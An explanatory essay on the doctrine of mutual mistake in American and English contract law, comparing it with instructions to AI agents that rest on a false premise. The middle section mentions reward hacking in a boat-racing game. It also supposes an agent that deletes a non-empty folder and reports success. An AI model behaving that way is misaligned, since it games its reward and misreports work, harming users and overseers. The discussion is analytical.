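# Mutual mistake in contract law and instructions to AI that rest on a false premise

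## What is a mistake about a basic assumption?

In contract law, a mutual mistake is a false belief about an existing fact that both parties hold when they make their contract. English courts call it common mistake. For example, the buyer and seller of a house may both believe that the drains work when they have leaked for years. A premise is any factual claim, stated or taken for granted, on which a contract or an instruction depends. A basic assumption is a premise so central that the parties made their contract on the understanding that it was true. If the mistake concerns a basic assumption, a court may release the party it harms from the contract.

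Instructions, like contracts, rest on premises. People now give many of their instructions to AI agents, programs built on language models that can delete files, cancel bookings or change accounts on a user's behalf, and some of those users are wrong about a present fact. Courts have spent well over a century deciding what should happen to a contract that was based on a false factual assumption from the start. The distinctions they drew make the two problems worth comparing.

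### Contracts and the Restatement

In American law, a contract is a promise or set of promises that the law will back with a remedy if the promisor breaks it. *Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017), a course pack for law students, reprints the standard definitions. Making a contract ordinarily requires a bargain, in which both parties show that they assent to an exchange and each gives consideration, which is what one side gives or promises in return for what it gets. Assent here means outward assent, so a man who signs a contract to buy a flat has assented to the purchase even if he privately thinks the paper only reserves it for him. Mistake is therefore usually a ground for escaping a contract that the parties did make.

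Those definitions come from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. Contract law in the United States is largely common law, which judges develop case by case and which varies by state. The Restatement sets out its general principles in numbered sections. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, law professors and practising lawyers that dates from 1923, publishes the Restatement. Open Casebook's *Restatement (2d) of Contracts 347* dates the first version to 1932 and the second to 1979. According to the American Law Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Restatements are written mainly for courts and reflect the law as it stands "or might appropriately be stated by a court". The quoted phrase gives the drafters some room to propose rules they think courts should adopt.

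Courts do not have to follow a Restatement merely because the American Law Institute published it. *Relying on Restatements* (Balganesh, 2022) notes that first-year law students learn that Restatements are "highly persuasive" but not binding. Courts in every American jurisdiction cite them, and the Institute counted more than 210,000 judicial citations by July 2019. Under a Texas statute, Restatements "are not controlling", but *What is Persuasive Authority and When Does it Stop Being Persuasive* (2020) still advises lawyers there to cite them.

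The Restatement has changed how courts in at least one state, Michigan, analyze mistake. The Michigan Supreme Court had long asked whether a mistake concerned the substance of a thing or only its value. In *Lenawee County Board of Health v. Messerly*, Justice Ryan (1982) found that distinction "inexact and confusing" and replaced it with the Restatement's question of whether the mistake concerned a basic assumption of the contract.

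### Void and voidable

A void contract has no legal effect from the start. A voidable contract binds both parties until the party entitled to set it aside does so. Under the definition in section 7 of the Restatement, which Kim quotes in an article on contract defenses, that party can instead ratify the contract, which ends the power to set it aside. Duress can make a contract void or voidable. According to RVCC's textbook chapter *Real Assent*, a contract made under physical violence is void, while other wrongful pressure ordinarily makes a contract voidable.

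Under section 152 of the Restatement, a mutual mistake makes a contract voidable by the party it hurts if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, materially affected the exchange, and was not a risk that party bore. The usual remedy is rescission, which sets the contract aside and returns what the parties exchanged. Because the contract is only voidable, the disadvantaged party may choose to keep the bargain after learning the true facts.

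Judges have not always distinguished void contracts from voidable ones. *Sherwood v. Walker*, an 1887 Michigan case, concerned a cow that buyer and seller both thought was barren but that turned out to be pregnant. The court wrote that there was "no contract" to sell the cow as she actually was. A few lines later it concluded that the sellers "had a right to rescind", which implies that a contract existed.

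### A belief that is not in accord with the facts

Section 151 defines a mistake as "a belief that is not in accord with the facts". Ryan adopted those words for Michigan in 1982, and the state's Court of Appeals was still starting from them forty years later, in an opinion on the Michigan Courts (2022) website about a property whose acreage the parties had allegedly got wrong. (It refused to rescind.)

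Section 151 defines a mistake more narrowly than everyday usage does. It covers only a false belief that a party held when making the contract. People also call a careless act a mistake, and some courts have done so too. FindLaw's *Am Jur 2d*, an extract from a legal encyclopedia, records a rival definition that covers unintentional acts and omissions.

The mistaken belief must also be about the facts as they stood when the contract was made, so a wrong prediction does not qualify. An investor who buys a block of flats expecting rents to rise cannot plead mistake when they fall, because on the day of the sale there was not yet any fact about next year's rents.

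That line can be hard to draw, as *Lenawee* shows. In March 1977 Carl and Nancy Pickles agreed to buy a three-unit apartment building on a 600-square-foot plot from William and Martha Messerly for $25,500. Five or six days later they found raw sewage coming out of the ground, and the county obtained an order barring anyone from living there. The Messerlys argued that the defect arose after the signing, so nobody was mistaken when they made the contract. Ryan looked at the plot's history and found that an earlier owner had installed an illegal septic tank before 1971. A lawful system for three families needed 2,500 square feet, and the sale of the adjoining acre in 1976 had left far too little land for one. The belief that the building could lawfully house tenants was therefore already false on the day of the contract, and the leak only revealed the error. Ryan drew the general rule that the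 relevant date is when a belief becomes false, regardless of when someone discovers the error.

Two other kinds of error look like mistakes of fact, but the law treats them differently. One is a misunderstanding of words. In the classic English case, the contract was for cotton due to arrive on a ship called the *Peerless*, but two ships of that name were sailing from Bombay and each side had a different one in mind. The resulting rule is now section 20 of the Restatement. According to RVCC, there is no mutual assent if the parties attach materially different meanings to what they said and neither knows, or has reason to know, what the other meant. Buyer and seller may each have every fact about their own ship right and still not have agreed on anything.

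The other is a slip in writing the contract down. Suppose the parties agree on a price of $52,000, but the typed document says $25,000. They know the facts and agree on the terms, but the document records the price incorrectly. Section 155 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* allows a court to reform the writing, that is, to correct it so that it expresses the agreement, without undoing the deal.

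"Mutual mistake" has two senses in the legal dictionary that Cavanagh (2006) consulted for the Michigan Supreme Court in *Ford Motor Company v City of Woodhaven*. In the first, each party misunderstands the other's intent. In the second, both parties share and rely on the same error. This report concerns only the second.

The Ford case also addresses when two parties share an error. Ford had overstated its taxable property, in part by listing some assets twice. Local assessors accepted its statements and taxed Ford too heavily. A lower court saw two different errors, since Ford wrongly believed that the assets were taxable and the assessors wrongly believed that Ford's paperwork was accurate. Justice Cavanagh thought that made no practical difference. He held that an assessor who relies only on the taxpayer's statement has in effect adopted it as his own belief, even though the law did not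 bind assessors to the statement and gave them ways to check it. The case involved a tax-refund statute, but the court read the phrase "mutual mistake of fact" in its common-law sense.

### The folder that is not empty

Most of these distinctions carry over to an example in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A user tells an AI agent, "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." The folder holds one file. The wording comes from an experiment on whether AI agents act on such claims. The user is the principal, the person on whose behalf an agent, human or AI, acts and whose instructions it follows. This is a false-premise instruction because the premise, that the folder is empty, was already untrue when the user gave the instruction.

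The instruction to delete the folder is clear, since only one folder has that name and everyone knows what deleting it involves. The doubt is whether the user would still want it deleted if they knew about the file. Zhao and colleagues also give an example of an ambiguous instruction, "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", where the system holds two reservations under her name and the agent cannot tell which one the user wants to cancel.

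The two problems overlap. Zhao and colleagues treat both requests as resting on claims, one stated (the folder is empty) and the other taken for granted (a single reservation fits the name), so the user with two Silvas on file may well have a fact wrong too. But they count deleting the folder as certainly wrong and cancelling the reservation in view as only possibly wrong, since it may be the one the user meant. That rule is fair for scoring an experiment but a little strong for an office, where the user might not mind losing one stray file. Whether the emptiness of the folder was a basic assumption or a passing remark depends on what the user cared about, which we can't determine from the sentence alone.

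Small changes to the story would make it a different problem. If the user had typed "Q3 Drafts" but meant "Q2 Drafts", the error would be a slip of expression. If the user had written "nobody will need it again", that would be a prediction.

A change in timing matters most. Suppose the folder is empty at nine o'clock, when the user writes, and a colleague saves a file in it at five past. The premise was true when the user gave the instruction and became false afterwards. Contract law deals with such cases under impracticability and frustration, doctrines that excuse a party when a basic assumption fails and performance becomes unreasonably hard or pointless. An agent that opens the folder at ten past nine finds one file in either version, so the discovery, as with the sewage in *Lenawee*, does not show when the belief became false.

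### Why compare instructions with contracts?

The case for using contract law to think about AI owes much to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018). The paper starts with the reward function, the formula a designer uses to score an AI system's possible actions in each situation. Designers try to make this formula match what people want, but regularly fail. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the point-scoring targets without ever finishing the race.

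Economists knew this difficulty from contracts between human principals and agents. Ideally the principal would write a complete contingent contract that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. In practice people cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes time and money, and a court may be unable to verify some of the facts that determine payment. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that an AI's objective is incomplete for much the same reasons, and that the gaps are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

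Contracts still work because law and custom fill in what they leave out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of carrying boxes across a room. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase that has appeared in its path, while a human worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes will walk around it. She reads into the contract an implied term against breaking things, since she can expect a claim for damages, a lost job or embarrassment if she ignores it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need some similar way of drawing on norms outside the stated objective.

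Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, extend the argument to language models. The principal is the developer or user, the agent is the model, and the contract is a pair (*a*, *r*), where *a* is the model's action and *r* is a function that assigns a numerical reward to each combination of prompt and response. This use of "contract" is quite different from the legal one, since a model "rejects" a contract when its outputs fail to converge on the desired ones, rather than by turning down an offer as a person would.

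A false premise differs slightly from the kind of gap these writers had in mind. The box-carrying contract doesn't mention vases, and there was no vase when the worker took the job. In the folder instruction, the user does mention the folder's contents but wrongly describes it as empty, and doesn't say what the agent should do if it isn't. Parties to a contract likewise don't say what should happen if a premise is false when neither of them doubts it, and the rules on mistake then determine the outcome.

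That answer carries over only partly, because an instruction is not an exchange between two parties with opposed interests. The user may have a contract with the company that provides the AI, but the request to delete a folder is not a further bargain in which the agent gives something up for a price. In *Lenawee*, enforcing the sale hurt the Pickleses and helped the Messerlys, and Ryan saw the court's task as deciding which of two blameless parties should bear the loss. In the folder case, the agent doesn't profit from deleting the file, and it gives up no bargain if it stops to ask. An important reason for holding a mistaken party to a contract is that the other side has a claim to what it was promised, and that reason doesn't apply to the instruction.

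Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raised this difference. They wrote that human agents have their own interests, while an AI and its designer in principle share one goal. But wherever a system's reward departs from what people want, they added, the system may pursue the reward at people's expense. An agent whose training rewarded finished tasks might therefore delete the folder and report success. This would be a conflict between an agent and its own principal, which agency law covers, as the rules for people who act on behalf of others. The rules on mutual mistake developed instead for parties who each entered a bargain for their own benefit.

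## When does American law undo a contract made on a false premise?

Section 152 of the Restatement allows a party to undo a contract for mutual mistake if both parties were mistaken when they contracted, the mistake concerned a basic assumption and materially affected the exchange, and the party seeking relief does not bear the risk under section 154. *"Don't Have a Cow" . . . or the Restatement (Second)* (Epstein and Eastes, 2019), a critical study of the two sections, cites a federal appeals decision that required clear and convincing evidence of every element. This is a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, where a party wins if its account is more likely than not to be true.

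### Shared, basic and material

To apply section 152, a court has to determine what both parties believed when they made the contract. By the time of trial, they usually agree on the true facts but disagree about what each of them believed. Each has an interest in remembering it a certain way, so judges tend to infer the beliefs from other evidence, such as the price. If only one party was mistaken, that party has to meet the further conditions of section 153.

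Contracts often don't state the basic assumptions behind them. The buyer and seller of a flat, for example, don't write down that the building is still standing. Epstein and Eastes doubt that even the most thorough commercial agreement lists every factual assumption behind it, and people who draft their own agreements may leave out most of them. They quote one reading under which an assumption is basic if it was, or would have been, a deciding factor in making the contract at all. Courts seldom refuse relief on the ground that an assumption wasn't basic, probably because few people pay for a lawsuit over a mistake that didn't matter to them, but an Alaska court did so in 2012.

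A mistake can concern a basic assumption and still make little difference to the exchange. Suppose the buyer and seller of a field both believe it measures ten acres, and it measures 9.98. They may well have based their bargain on the acreage, but the buyer gets almost exactly what the price was meant to cover. Under the first Restatement, published in 1932, either party could avoid the contract if enforcing it would be materially more onerous to that party than if the shared belief had been true. Under the second Restatement, the test is the mistake's effect on the exchange, and only the party that the mistake hurts can avoid the contract. Epstein and Eastes are not sure that the new wording made the test any clearer.

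### Risk that the contract assigns

The last requirement causes most of the difficulty. Under the American Law Institute's text of section 154, a party bears the risk of a mistake, which defeats its claim, if the agreement assigns the risk to that party, if the party knew that its knowledge was limited and went ahead anyway, or if the court assigns the risk to that party because doing so is reasonable in the circumstances.

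The Restatement uses a sale of land to illustrate how an agreement can assign the risk of a mistake to one party. Both parties believe that the seller has good title, though neither has searched the records, and the contract provides that the seller will convey only such title as he has. The title turns out to be defective. The buyer can't avoid the contract, because he agreed to take whatever title the seller had.

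The same point decided *Lenawee*, the case of the apartment building with the illegal septic tank. In one clause of the contract, the buyers, the Pickleses, stated that they had examined the property and agreed "to accept same in its present condition". The trial court found that neither side had known about the tank, and it held the buyers to that clause. A divided Court of Appeals reversed. The majority reasoned that the parties had meant to buy and sell rental property, and that the Pickleses had received a building worthless both as a rental and as a single-family home.

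In the Michigan Supreme Court, Ryan agreed with the Court of Appeals that the mistake concerned a basic assumption and materially affected the exchange, but he refused rescission. As Epstein and Eastes recount, he read the words about present condition as an "as is" clause and held under section 154(a) that it assigned the loss to the buyers. The Pickleses therefore had to keep a building that nobody could lawfully live in, even though they had proved everything that section 152 requires about the mistake itself.

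An "as is" clause would do little if it covered only the defects the buyer had already noticed, since a buyer who knows of a defect can bargain over it directly. The clause can therefore apply even if the Pickleses never had a buried tank in mind when they agreed to take the property as it stood. Epstein and Eastes accept the result in *Lenawee* but object to the implication in the court's language that such a clause burdens only the buyer. They think the seller also accepts the risk that the property has unexpected advantages. The Michigan Court of Appeals decided a case much like that in 1986. Both sides had wrongly thought that the land could not support a sewage system, so the price was low, and the buyer later found a suitable spot. The court left the loss with the sellers.

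Later Michigan judges have not required the words "as is". In 2016 the Court of Appeals considered a sale of land that turned out to contain wetlands, which limited what the owner could build. The buyer had agreed in the contract that the seller made no representations or warranties about the condition of the premises. The court refused rescission because it thought that granting it would leave that clause with no meaning.

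### Conscious ignorance

A party may also bear the risk when no clause in the contract assigns it. Under section 154(b), this happens when a party knows at the time of contracting that his knowledge of the relevant facts is limited but treats it as sufficient. Lawyers call this conscious ignorance. Arthur Corbin, the author of a leading contracts treatise, explained in the 1950s that there is really no mistake in such a case, because the parties knew of the uncertainty, estimated their chances and set the price accordingly.

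In the Restatement's illustration, two parties negotiate a contract that relies on a surveyor's report. One proposes a term allowing cancellation if the report contains a material error, but the other refuses, and they sign without the term. When the report proves wrong, the party who proposed the term cannot avoid the contract, because he had considered the possible error and signed without protection against it.

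Real cases are usually less clear-cut. In the Nevada Supreme Court case *Land Baron Invs., Inc. v. Bonnie Springs Family Ltd. P'ship*, a development company called Land Baron and two individuals had agreed in 2004 to buy undeveloped land on the outskirts of Las Vegas for $17,190,000. Land Baron wanted to build a subdivision there but could not secure access to the property or find a workable source of water. It then sued to rescind the contract, arguing that both sides had wrongly believed that the access and water rights would be sufficient.

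The court ruled for the seller without a trial on that claim and adopted section 154(b) as Nevada law. According to the American Law Institute's *The Institute in the Courts* (2017), the court found that Land Baron had accepted the risk by going ahead on limited knowledge. Land Baron was a sophisticated purchaser and had drafted the contract itself, yet it made no provision for water or basic infrastructure in a large neighbourhood in a remote place. It had not done its due diligence, and there was no evidence that the seller had ever told it that water and utilities would be available. Epstein and Eastes also cite the court's remark that a mere "hope that things will work out" is not a reasonable belief about the facts. On that reasoning, Land Baron had no false belief about water, because it had never found out enough to form one.

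The Nevada court has continued to apply the rule. Ramey (2016), in *Anderson v. Sanchez 132 Nev. Adv. Op. 34 (Apr. 28 2016)*, summarises a decision from the following year that again denied rescission to a party who treated limited knowledge as enough. In a later case, a company argued that it should not bear the risk because the other side had drafted the agreement. The Nevada Supreme Court replied that in *Land Baron* it had mentioned who drafted the agreement but had never held that a non-drafting party cannot bear the risk.

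Andrew Kull, a law professor quoted by Epstein and Eastes, pointed out that section 154(b), read literally, would cover every contracting party, since everyone who makes a contract knows their information is imperfect and treats it as good enough. Kenneth Schneyer's reading is more workable because it limits the rule to people who are unusually aware of their own ignorance about a particular matter. The party who asked for a cancellation term and didn't get one plainly had that awareness. Land Baron is a less certain example. Its experience and its failure to inquire show what it ought to have realised about water in the desert, and the court treated them as good evidence of what it did realise.

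The distinction also applies to instructions. In the folder example, the user stated flatly that "Q3 Drafts" was empty. If the user had written "I haven't looked inside, but delete it anyway", a file inside would not have contradicted anything they believed, and their situation would have been closer to conscious ignorance than to mistake.

### Carelessness

Conscious ignorance differs from ordinary carelessness. Under section 157, a party who carelessly failed to learn the facts can still get relief, unless the carelessness was so serious that it fell short of good faith and fair dealing. A buyer who never thinks to ask about the drains is careless and may still rescind, but one who wonders about them, decides that an inspection costs too much and signs anyway has taken a risk.

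Courts have a practical reason to be lenient with carelessness. Enough checking would have prevented nearly every mistake that comes before them, so a rule that barred careless parties from relief would leave very little of the doctrine. The Pickleses could have had someone dig up the septic tank before they bought the building. They lost because of the clause they had signed, and their failure to investigate would not have been enough to defeat their claim.

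Courts do not always separate carelessness from assumption of the risk. In *Land Baron*, for example, the judges treated the buyer's lack of due diligence as a sign that it had assumed the risk. Pennsylvania's suggested standard jury instruction goes further. Under the version Epstein and Eastes reproduce, a party bears the risk if it could have protected itself from the mistake and did not. That is close to the reverse of section 157, and a juror who followed it literally would find against almost anyone who had failed to hire an inspector.

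### Risk that the court assigns

If the contract is silent and nobody was consciously ignorant, a judge may still use section 154(c) to place the risk on the party seeking relief, if that is reasonable in the circumstances. Under the official comment, judges should consider the parties' purposes and use their own general knowledge of how people behave when they bargain.

In a 2008 California case, Jean Simes had paid an insurance company a single premium of $321,131 for a life annuity, which would pay her monthly until she died. She received three payments, learned that she had ovarian cancer and died less than a week later. Her estate argued that she had not known she was terminally ill when she bought the annuity. Because the illness already existed then, her ignorance of it met the definition of a mistake. The court nevertheless put the risk on Simes, because the possibility of an early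 death is part of buying an annuity. Likewise, an insurer can't ask for its money back if a buyer turns out to be healthier than anyone supposed and lives to a hundred.

The result would probably differ if the annuity depended on the life of another person who had already died when the insurer issued it. Edward Rabin, whose 1967 article closely anticipated the modern rule, thought the buyer could then rescind. People who buy annuities accept the risk that the person will die soon, but they don't ordinarily accept the risk that the person is already dead.

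Sellers of land ordinarily bear the risk that it contains valuable minerals. A federal court made an exception in 2008. During the Second World War, the United States government had taken almost 36,000 acres in Kentucky for an army training site and paid about $3.7 million. It later leased and sold the mineral rights for more than $34 million. The court decided that leaving the risk with the former owners would be unjust, because the pressures of war had made it impractical for them to investigate what was under their land or work out its value.

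### Rose 2d of Aberlone

*Sherwood v. Walker* is much older than these rules, but American law students still learn mutual mistake from it. According to Morse's opinion for the Michigan Supreme Court, the Walkers imported and bred polled Angus cattle. Theodore Sherwood, a banker who also ran a farm, wanted to buy some of their stock but found nothing he liked at their main premises in Ontario. They told him they had a few cattle on another farm at Greenfield, Michigan, but that these were probably barren. He went to look on 5 May 1886 and became interested in a cow called Rose 2d of Aberlone.

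They agreed by telephone that Sherwood would pay 5½ cents a pound, live weight, with fifty pounds deducted for shrinkage. On 15 May the Walkers confirmed the sale by letter and enclosed an order for their farm manager, George Graham, to deliver the cow. Rose later weighed 1,420 pounds, so the formula gives a price of $75.35. The Walkers said she had cost them $850 and would be worth between $750 and $1,000 if she could breed.

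Graham then told the Walkers that he thought Rose was pregnant. On 20 May they telegraphed Sherwood to tell him this and call off the sale. Sherwood came to the farm the next day with his order, but Graham would not hand her over. Sherwood offered Hiram Walker the $80, and Walker refused it. Sherwood sued for possession of Rose, who had her calf in October, and won in the lower courts. The circuit judge told the jury that it did not matter whether she was pregnant.

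The Supreme Court reversed and ordered a new trial. Morse distinguished the substance of a thing from its qualities. There is no contract if the thing delivered differs in substance from the thing the parties bargained for, but the contract binds if it differs only in some quality, even when the mistaken belief led the parties to make the contract. So if both sides honestly believe a horse is sound and it turns out not to be, the buyer must still pay the full price unless the seller gave a warranty.

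A cow's barrenness does not obviously fall on the other side of that line. Morse conceded that the case was close and that Rose was the same animal the parties had in mind. But he thought the mistake "went to the very nature of the thing", because a breeding cow has different uses from a barren one and was worth about ten times as much. He added that a mistake about whether she was pregnant in a single season might not have been enough, but this mistake affected her character permanently.

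Justice Sherwood, who shared the buyer's surname, dissented in *Theodore C. Sherwood v. Hiram Walker et al*. He disagreed mainly about the facts. In his view, the buyer accepted that Rose was not then carrying a calf but thought she could be made to breed, and nothing in the record suggested that he wanted her for beef. The buyer and sellers therefore did not share a belief that she was barren. Nobody could be sure whether she would breed, the buyer judged this better than the sellers did, and "each party took his chances".

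Justice Sherwood, dissenting, compared the sale to that of a racehorse. Suppose an owner has never gotten a horse to run a mile in under three minutes and sells it for $300 to a buyer who believes it can go much faster. A few days later the horse runs a mile in two minutes and sixteen seconds and is worth $20,000. Justice Sherwood thought no court would let the seller take the horse back.

The majority's decision, the best-known American example of relief for mutual mistake, left it to a new jury to decide who should keep Rose. It held that the first jury should have been told to find for the Walkers if both sides had understood her to be barren and useless for breeding. Epstein and Eastes report that the jury at the new trial received that instruction and found for the buyer, so the Walkers lost the cow.

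### How would the case come out now?

Applying sections 152 and 154 would change the dispute but not make it much easier to settle. The Walkers would first have to prove that Sherwood shared their belief. The price supports them, since a buyer who pays by the pound and gets a breeding cow for about $75 appears to be buying beef. Sherwood's testimony, his interest in fine breeding stock and the second jury's verdict count against them. If he believed that she would probably breed, only the Walkers were mistaken and section 152 doesn't apply. If he only hoped that she might, he could still have shared the assumption that she was barren, so much depends on how confident he was.

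The timing is less of a problem. Rose must have been pregnant when she was sold in May, although Epstein and Eastes note that neither Michigan opinion states this. She calved in October, and a cow carries a calf for about nine months, so she must have conceived around the turn of the year. In any case, her ability to breed was an existing fact at the time of the contract. A search of cattle records by another law professor, Frank Snyder, suggests that she had given birth three years before, although apparently not in the two years after that.

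If both parties believed Rose was barren, that belief would easily count as a basic assumption of the contract, because the Walkers would never have sold a fertile cow at the price of beef. The mistake also plainly had a material effect on the exchange.

The remaining question is who bore the risk of the mistake. The contract had no clause about it. The argument for conscious ignorance rests on the Walkers' statement to Sherwood that the cattle at Greenfield were "probably" barren. Professional breeders who say this seem to know that they may be wrong, and according to the dissent, Sherwood found the cow on the farm in the company of a bull. A court could reasonably conclude that the Walkers noticed the uncertainty and sold anyway. It could also conclude that "probably" was ordinary caution, and that breeders who accepted less than a tenth of what the cow had cost them must have been sure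 she was barren.

Section 154(c) would also count against the Walkers if the court reached it. They had owned Rose and knew cattle, and as the dissent pointed out, if either side knew more about her, it was the Walkers. Sellers usually bear the risk that what they sell is worth more than they thought, as landowners do when the land they sell turns out to contain minerals. The Walkers would probably lose on this ground today, but a judge who found that both sides had really treated Rose as beef could rule for them without misapplying the section.

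### The one-dollar stone

Two years before the Michigan decision, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had refused to help a seller who made an even worse bargain. According to Taylor's opinion in *Wood v. Boynton*, Clarissa Wood went into a jeweller's shop to have a pin mended and took out a small straw-coloured stone. She asked the jeweller, Samuel Boynton, what it was and said she had been told it was a topaz. He said it might be, and offered her a dollar for it as a specimen. She declined, but in late December 1883 she needed money badly and came back to take the dollar.

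The stone was an uncut diamond worth about $700. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *Wood vs. Boynton, Wisconsin Supreme Court Decision* identifies it as the Eagle diamond, named after the village where Wood had found it. She offered Boynton $1.10, the dollar he had paid plus interest, and asked for the stone back. He refused, and she sued.

Taylor found that Boynton had never seen an uncut diamond and had no idea that this was one. Without fraud, the only other ground Taylor saw for getting the stone back was that the seller had delivered a different article from the one she sold, and that ground failed because Wood had put this very stone on the counter. He reasoned that if Wood had said she believed the stone was a diamond, but did not know, and Boynton had paid $500 for what turned out to be a topaz, Boynton could not have rescinded either.

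The two decisions are hard to reconcile. The Walkers should have lost under Taylor's test of identity, because Morse accepted that Rose was the animal they had sold. Wood had a strong case under Morse's test of nature, because a diamond differs from a topaz at least as much as a fertile cow differs from a barren one. Both judges and the Michigan dissenter relied on the same English precedent, *Kennedy v. Panama*.

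Kull noticed that each court left the property where it was when the mistake came to light. The Walkers still had their cow, and Wood had already handed over her stone. There is some sense in undoing finished transactions less readily than unfinished ones, but Morse can't have thought he was deciding on that basis, since he wrote that a party may avoid a sale for mistake even after it is complete.

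Section 154 better explains why Wood lost. E. Allan Farnsworth, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement's chapter on mistake, treated her case as one of conscious ignorance. She had owned the stone for a long time, had asked about it and heard only that it might be a topaz, and sold it without looking further. The Walkers, by contrast, had a definite if cautious opinion about Rose and based their price on it. The difference is one of degree, and a court could find that the Walkers were consciously ignorant too.

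### Does the test explain the results?

Epstein and Eastes argue that the Restatement has replaced one vague test with another. They found 47 reported decisions from 2007 through 2017 that directly applied section 154. Courts granted relief in five, three of which involved a mistake by only one side. The other two were the Kentucky land case and an Ohio dispute in which a developer had given a subcontractor the wrong measurements to bid on. Both courts called their case "unique", and neither said which part of section 154 it was applying.

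This count may understate how often such claims succeed, because people with strong claims often settle and the search picked out decisions in which the allocation of risk was in dispute. The search missed at least one success, a 2011 Indiana decision that undid the sale of a tractor because, unknown to both parties, someone had altered its identification number and nobody could legally resell it. The court relied on *Sherwood*. But the count corrects a false impression given by section 152, which makes a contract voidable "unless" the party bears the risk, as though relief were normal and risk the exception. The illustrations are lopsided too. All six for section 152 end with a voidable contract, on the stated assumption that the party does not bear the risk, and all six for section 154 end with no relief.

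A deeper objection is that the language of risk only labels a decision the judge has reached on other grounds. George Palmer made this point in 1962, when the second Restatement was still at an early stage, writing that placing the risk on a party was "often merely a way of stating the conclusion". Epstein and Eastes support it with the example of the annuity on a dead person's life. A court could say that the buyer never took the risk that the person was already dead or, in the language of *Sherwood*, that a dead annuitant differs in substance from a living one. A court could also use either formula to reach the opposite result.

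Schneyer went further and called the combination of the two sections a "tautological impossibility". If an assumption was basic, the party would have refused the contract without it. Yet under section 154(a) we must imagine that the same party agreed to be bound even if the assumption was false. This objection seems to me the weakest. A buyer may accept a small chance that the drains are bad, at the right price, and still refuse a house whose drains are certainly bad, just as an insurer covers possible losses but not certain ones.

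Farnsworth defended the analysis of risk on the grounds that it makes explicit how much discretion judges have in these cases and leads to more sensible results than arguments about identity and attributes. I think he was right for most of section 154. A lawyer can find out before trial whether a contract contains an "as is" clause, or whether a party asked for protection and failed to get it, and these facts bear on who ought to suffer the loss, unlike the question of whether fertility belongs to a cow's nature or is merely one of her qualities. Epstein and Eastes themselves accept that the outcomes under section 154(a) make sense.

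Palmer's criticism does hold for section 154(c). "Reasonable in the circumstances" gives a judge very little guidance, and the comment about human behaviour in bargains only suggests where to look. Epstein and Eastes would give up on rules altogether and say that a court may grant relief to the extent that facts inconsistent with an unstated assumption cause a disproportionate and unanticipated loss or gain. They are more candid about discretion, but their proposal leaves out the question that decided *Lenawee*. The Pickleses' loss was unanticipated and, on any ordinary view, disproportionate to what they received, so a judge applying the proposal would need some other reason to hold them to the clause they had signed.

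## Why does English law grant relief less often?

English law sets a stricter test than section 152. A shared mistake about a basic assumption undoes a contract only if it makes what the contract provides essentially different from what the parties believed they were dealing in. Upsetting the exchange is not enough. If the mistake meets the test, the contract is void from the start, whereas an American court would treat it as voidable. The test comes from a December 1931 decision by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in a dispute about two retirement payments.

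### Bell v Lever Brothers

Lever Brothers owned 99.5 per cent of the Niger Company, which traded in cocoa and other West African products and had been losing money for years. According to the House of Lords' *Bell v Lever Bros Ltd* (1931), Lever hired two men in 1923 to turn the company round. Ernest Bell, joint manager of a large London bank, became chairman on £8,000 a year. Walter Snelling, an accountant who had just helped Lever reduce its tax demands, became vice-chairman. In July 1926 each signed a new five-year contract, Bell on the same salary and Snelling on £6,000 a year.

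Bell and Snelling made the company profitable. In 1929 Lever merged it with a competitor and no longer needed them, so Lever agreed to pay Bell £30,000 and Snelling £20,000 to leave early. Australian Contract Law's *Bell v Lever Bros* quotes Lord Atkin's summary of the agreement with Bell, which describes the money as compensation for the end of his contracts and his loss of office.

Lever then discovered that both men had secretly traded in cocoa for themselves while running its cocoa business. This was a serious breach of their service contracts, so Lever could have dismissed them at once without paying anything. It sued to recover the £50,000.

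A London jury found that the dealings broke the service contracts and that Lever would not have settled if it had known about them. It also found that neither man had the dealings in mind when he settled, and it cleared both of fraud. (Whether they should have disclosed the dealings anyway is a separate question about employees' duties.) That left a shared mistake, because both sides had wrongly believed that Lever could end the contracts early only by agreement.

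The trial judge ordered the two men to repay the money, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The House of Lords reversed by three votes to two. Lord Blanesburgh, in the majority, relied on a defect in the way Lever had pleaded its case, though he said he would otherwise have agreed with the other two in the majority. Across the three courts, six of the nine judges thought the settlements could not stand. The Niger Company received £5 in damages and a further £1,360, and Bell and Snelling kept their payments.

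Lord Atkin set out the test in his speech. If someone sells an article that has already perished, or that the buyer already owns, the contract is void because there is nothing to transfer. A mistake about a quality of the thing makes the contract void only if both parties make it and the lack of that quality makes the thing "essentially different from the thing as it was believed to be". Lever failed this test because it had paid to end two particular contracts, and those contracts had ended. Lord Atkin thought it didn't matter that Lever could have gotten the same result another way, or that it would never have agreed if it had known the facts.

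He gave four examples of buyers who have no remedy if the seller made no promise or statement about the point. One pays the price of a sound horse for an unsound one. Another pays a high price for a modern copy of a picture that he and the seller both believe is an old master. A third takes a house that turns out to be uninhabitable. The fourth buys a roadside garage without knowing that a planned bypass will take away nearly all the passing traffic. He has no remedy even though the seller knows about the bypass and so doesn't share his mistake.

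Lord Atkin admitted that most people would call these results unjust. His example of the house shows how far his approach was from the later American rule. The Pickleses in *Lenawee* had to keep their uninhabitable building only because of a clause in the contract. Under Lord Atkin's approach, they would have had to keep it even without that clause.

### Did the case meet its own test?

The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Great Peace Shipping Ltd. v Tsavliris (International) Ltd* (2002) now governs the subject. Even so, the judges in that case easily understood why the lower courts had sided with Lever, which had paid a great deal to end contracts it had the right to end anyway. Lord Warrington, who dissented in 1931, thought the error "as fundamental to the bargain as any error one can imagine".

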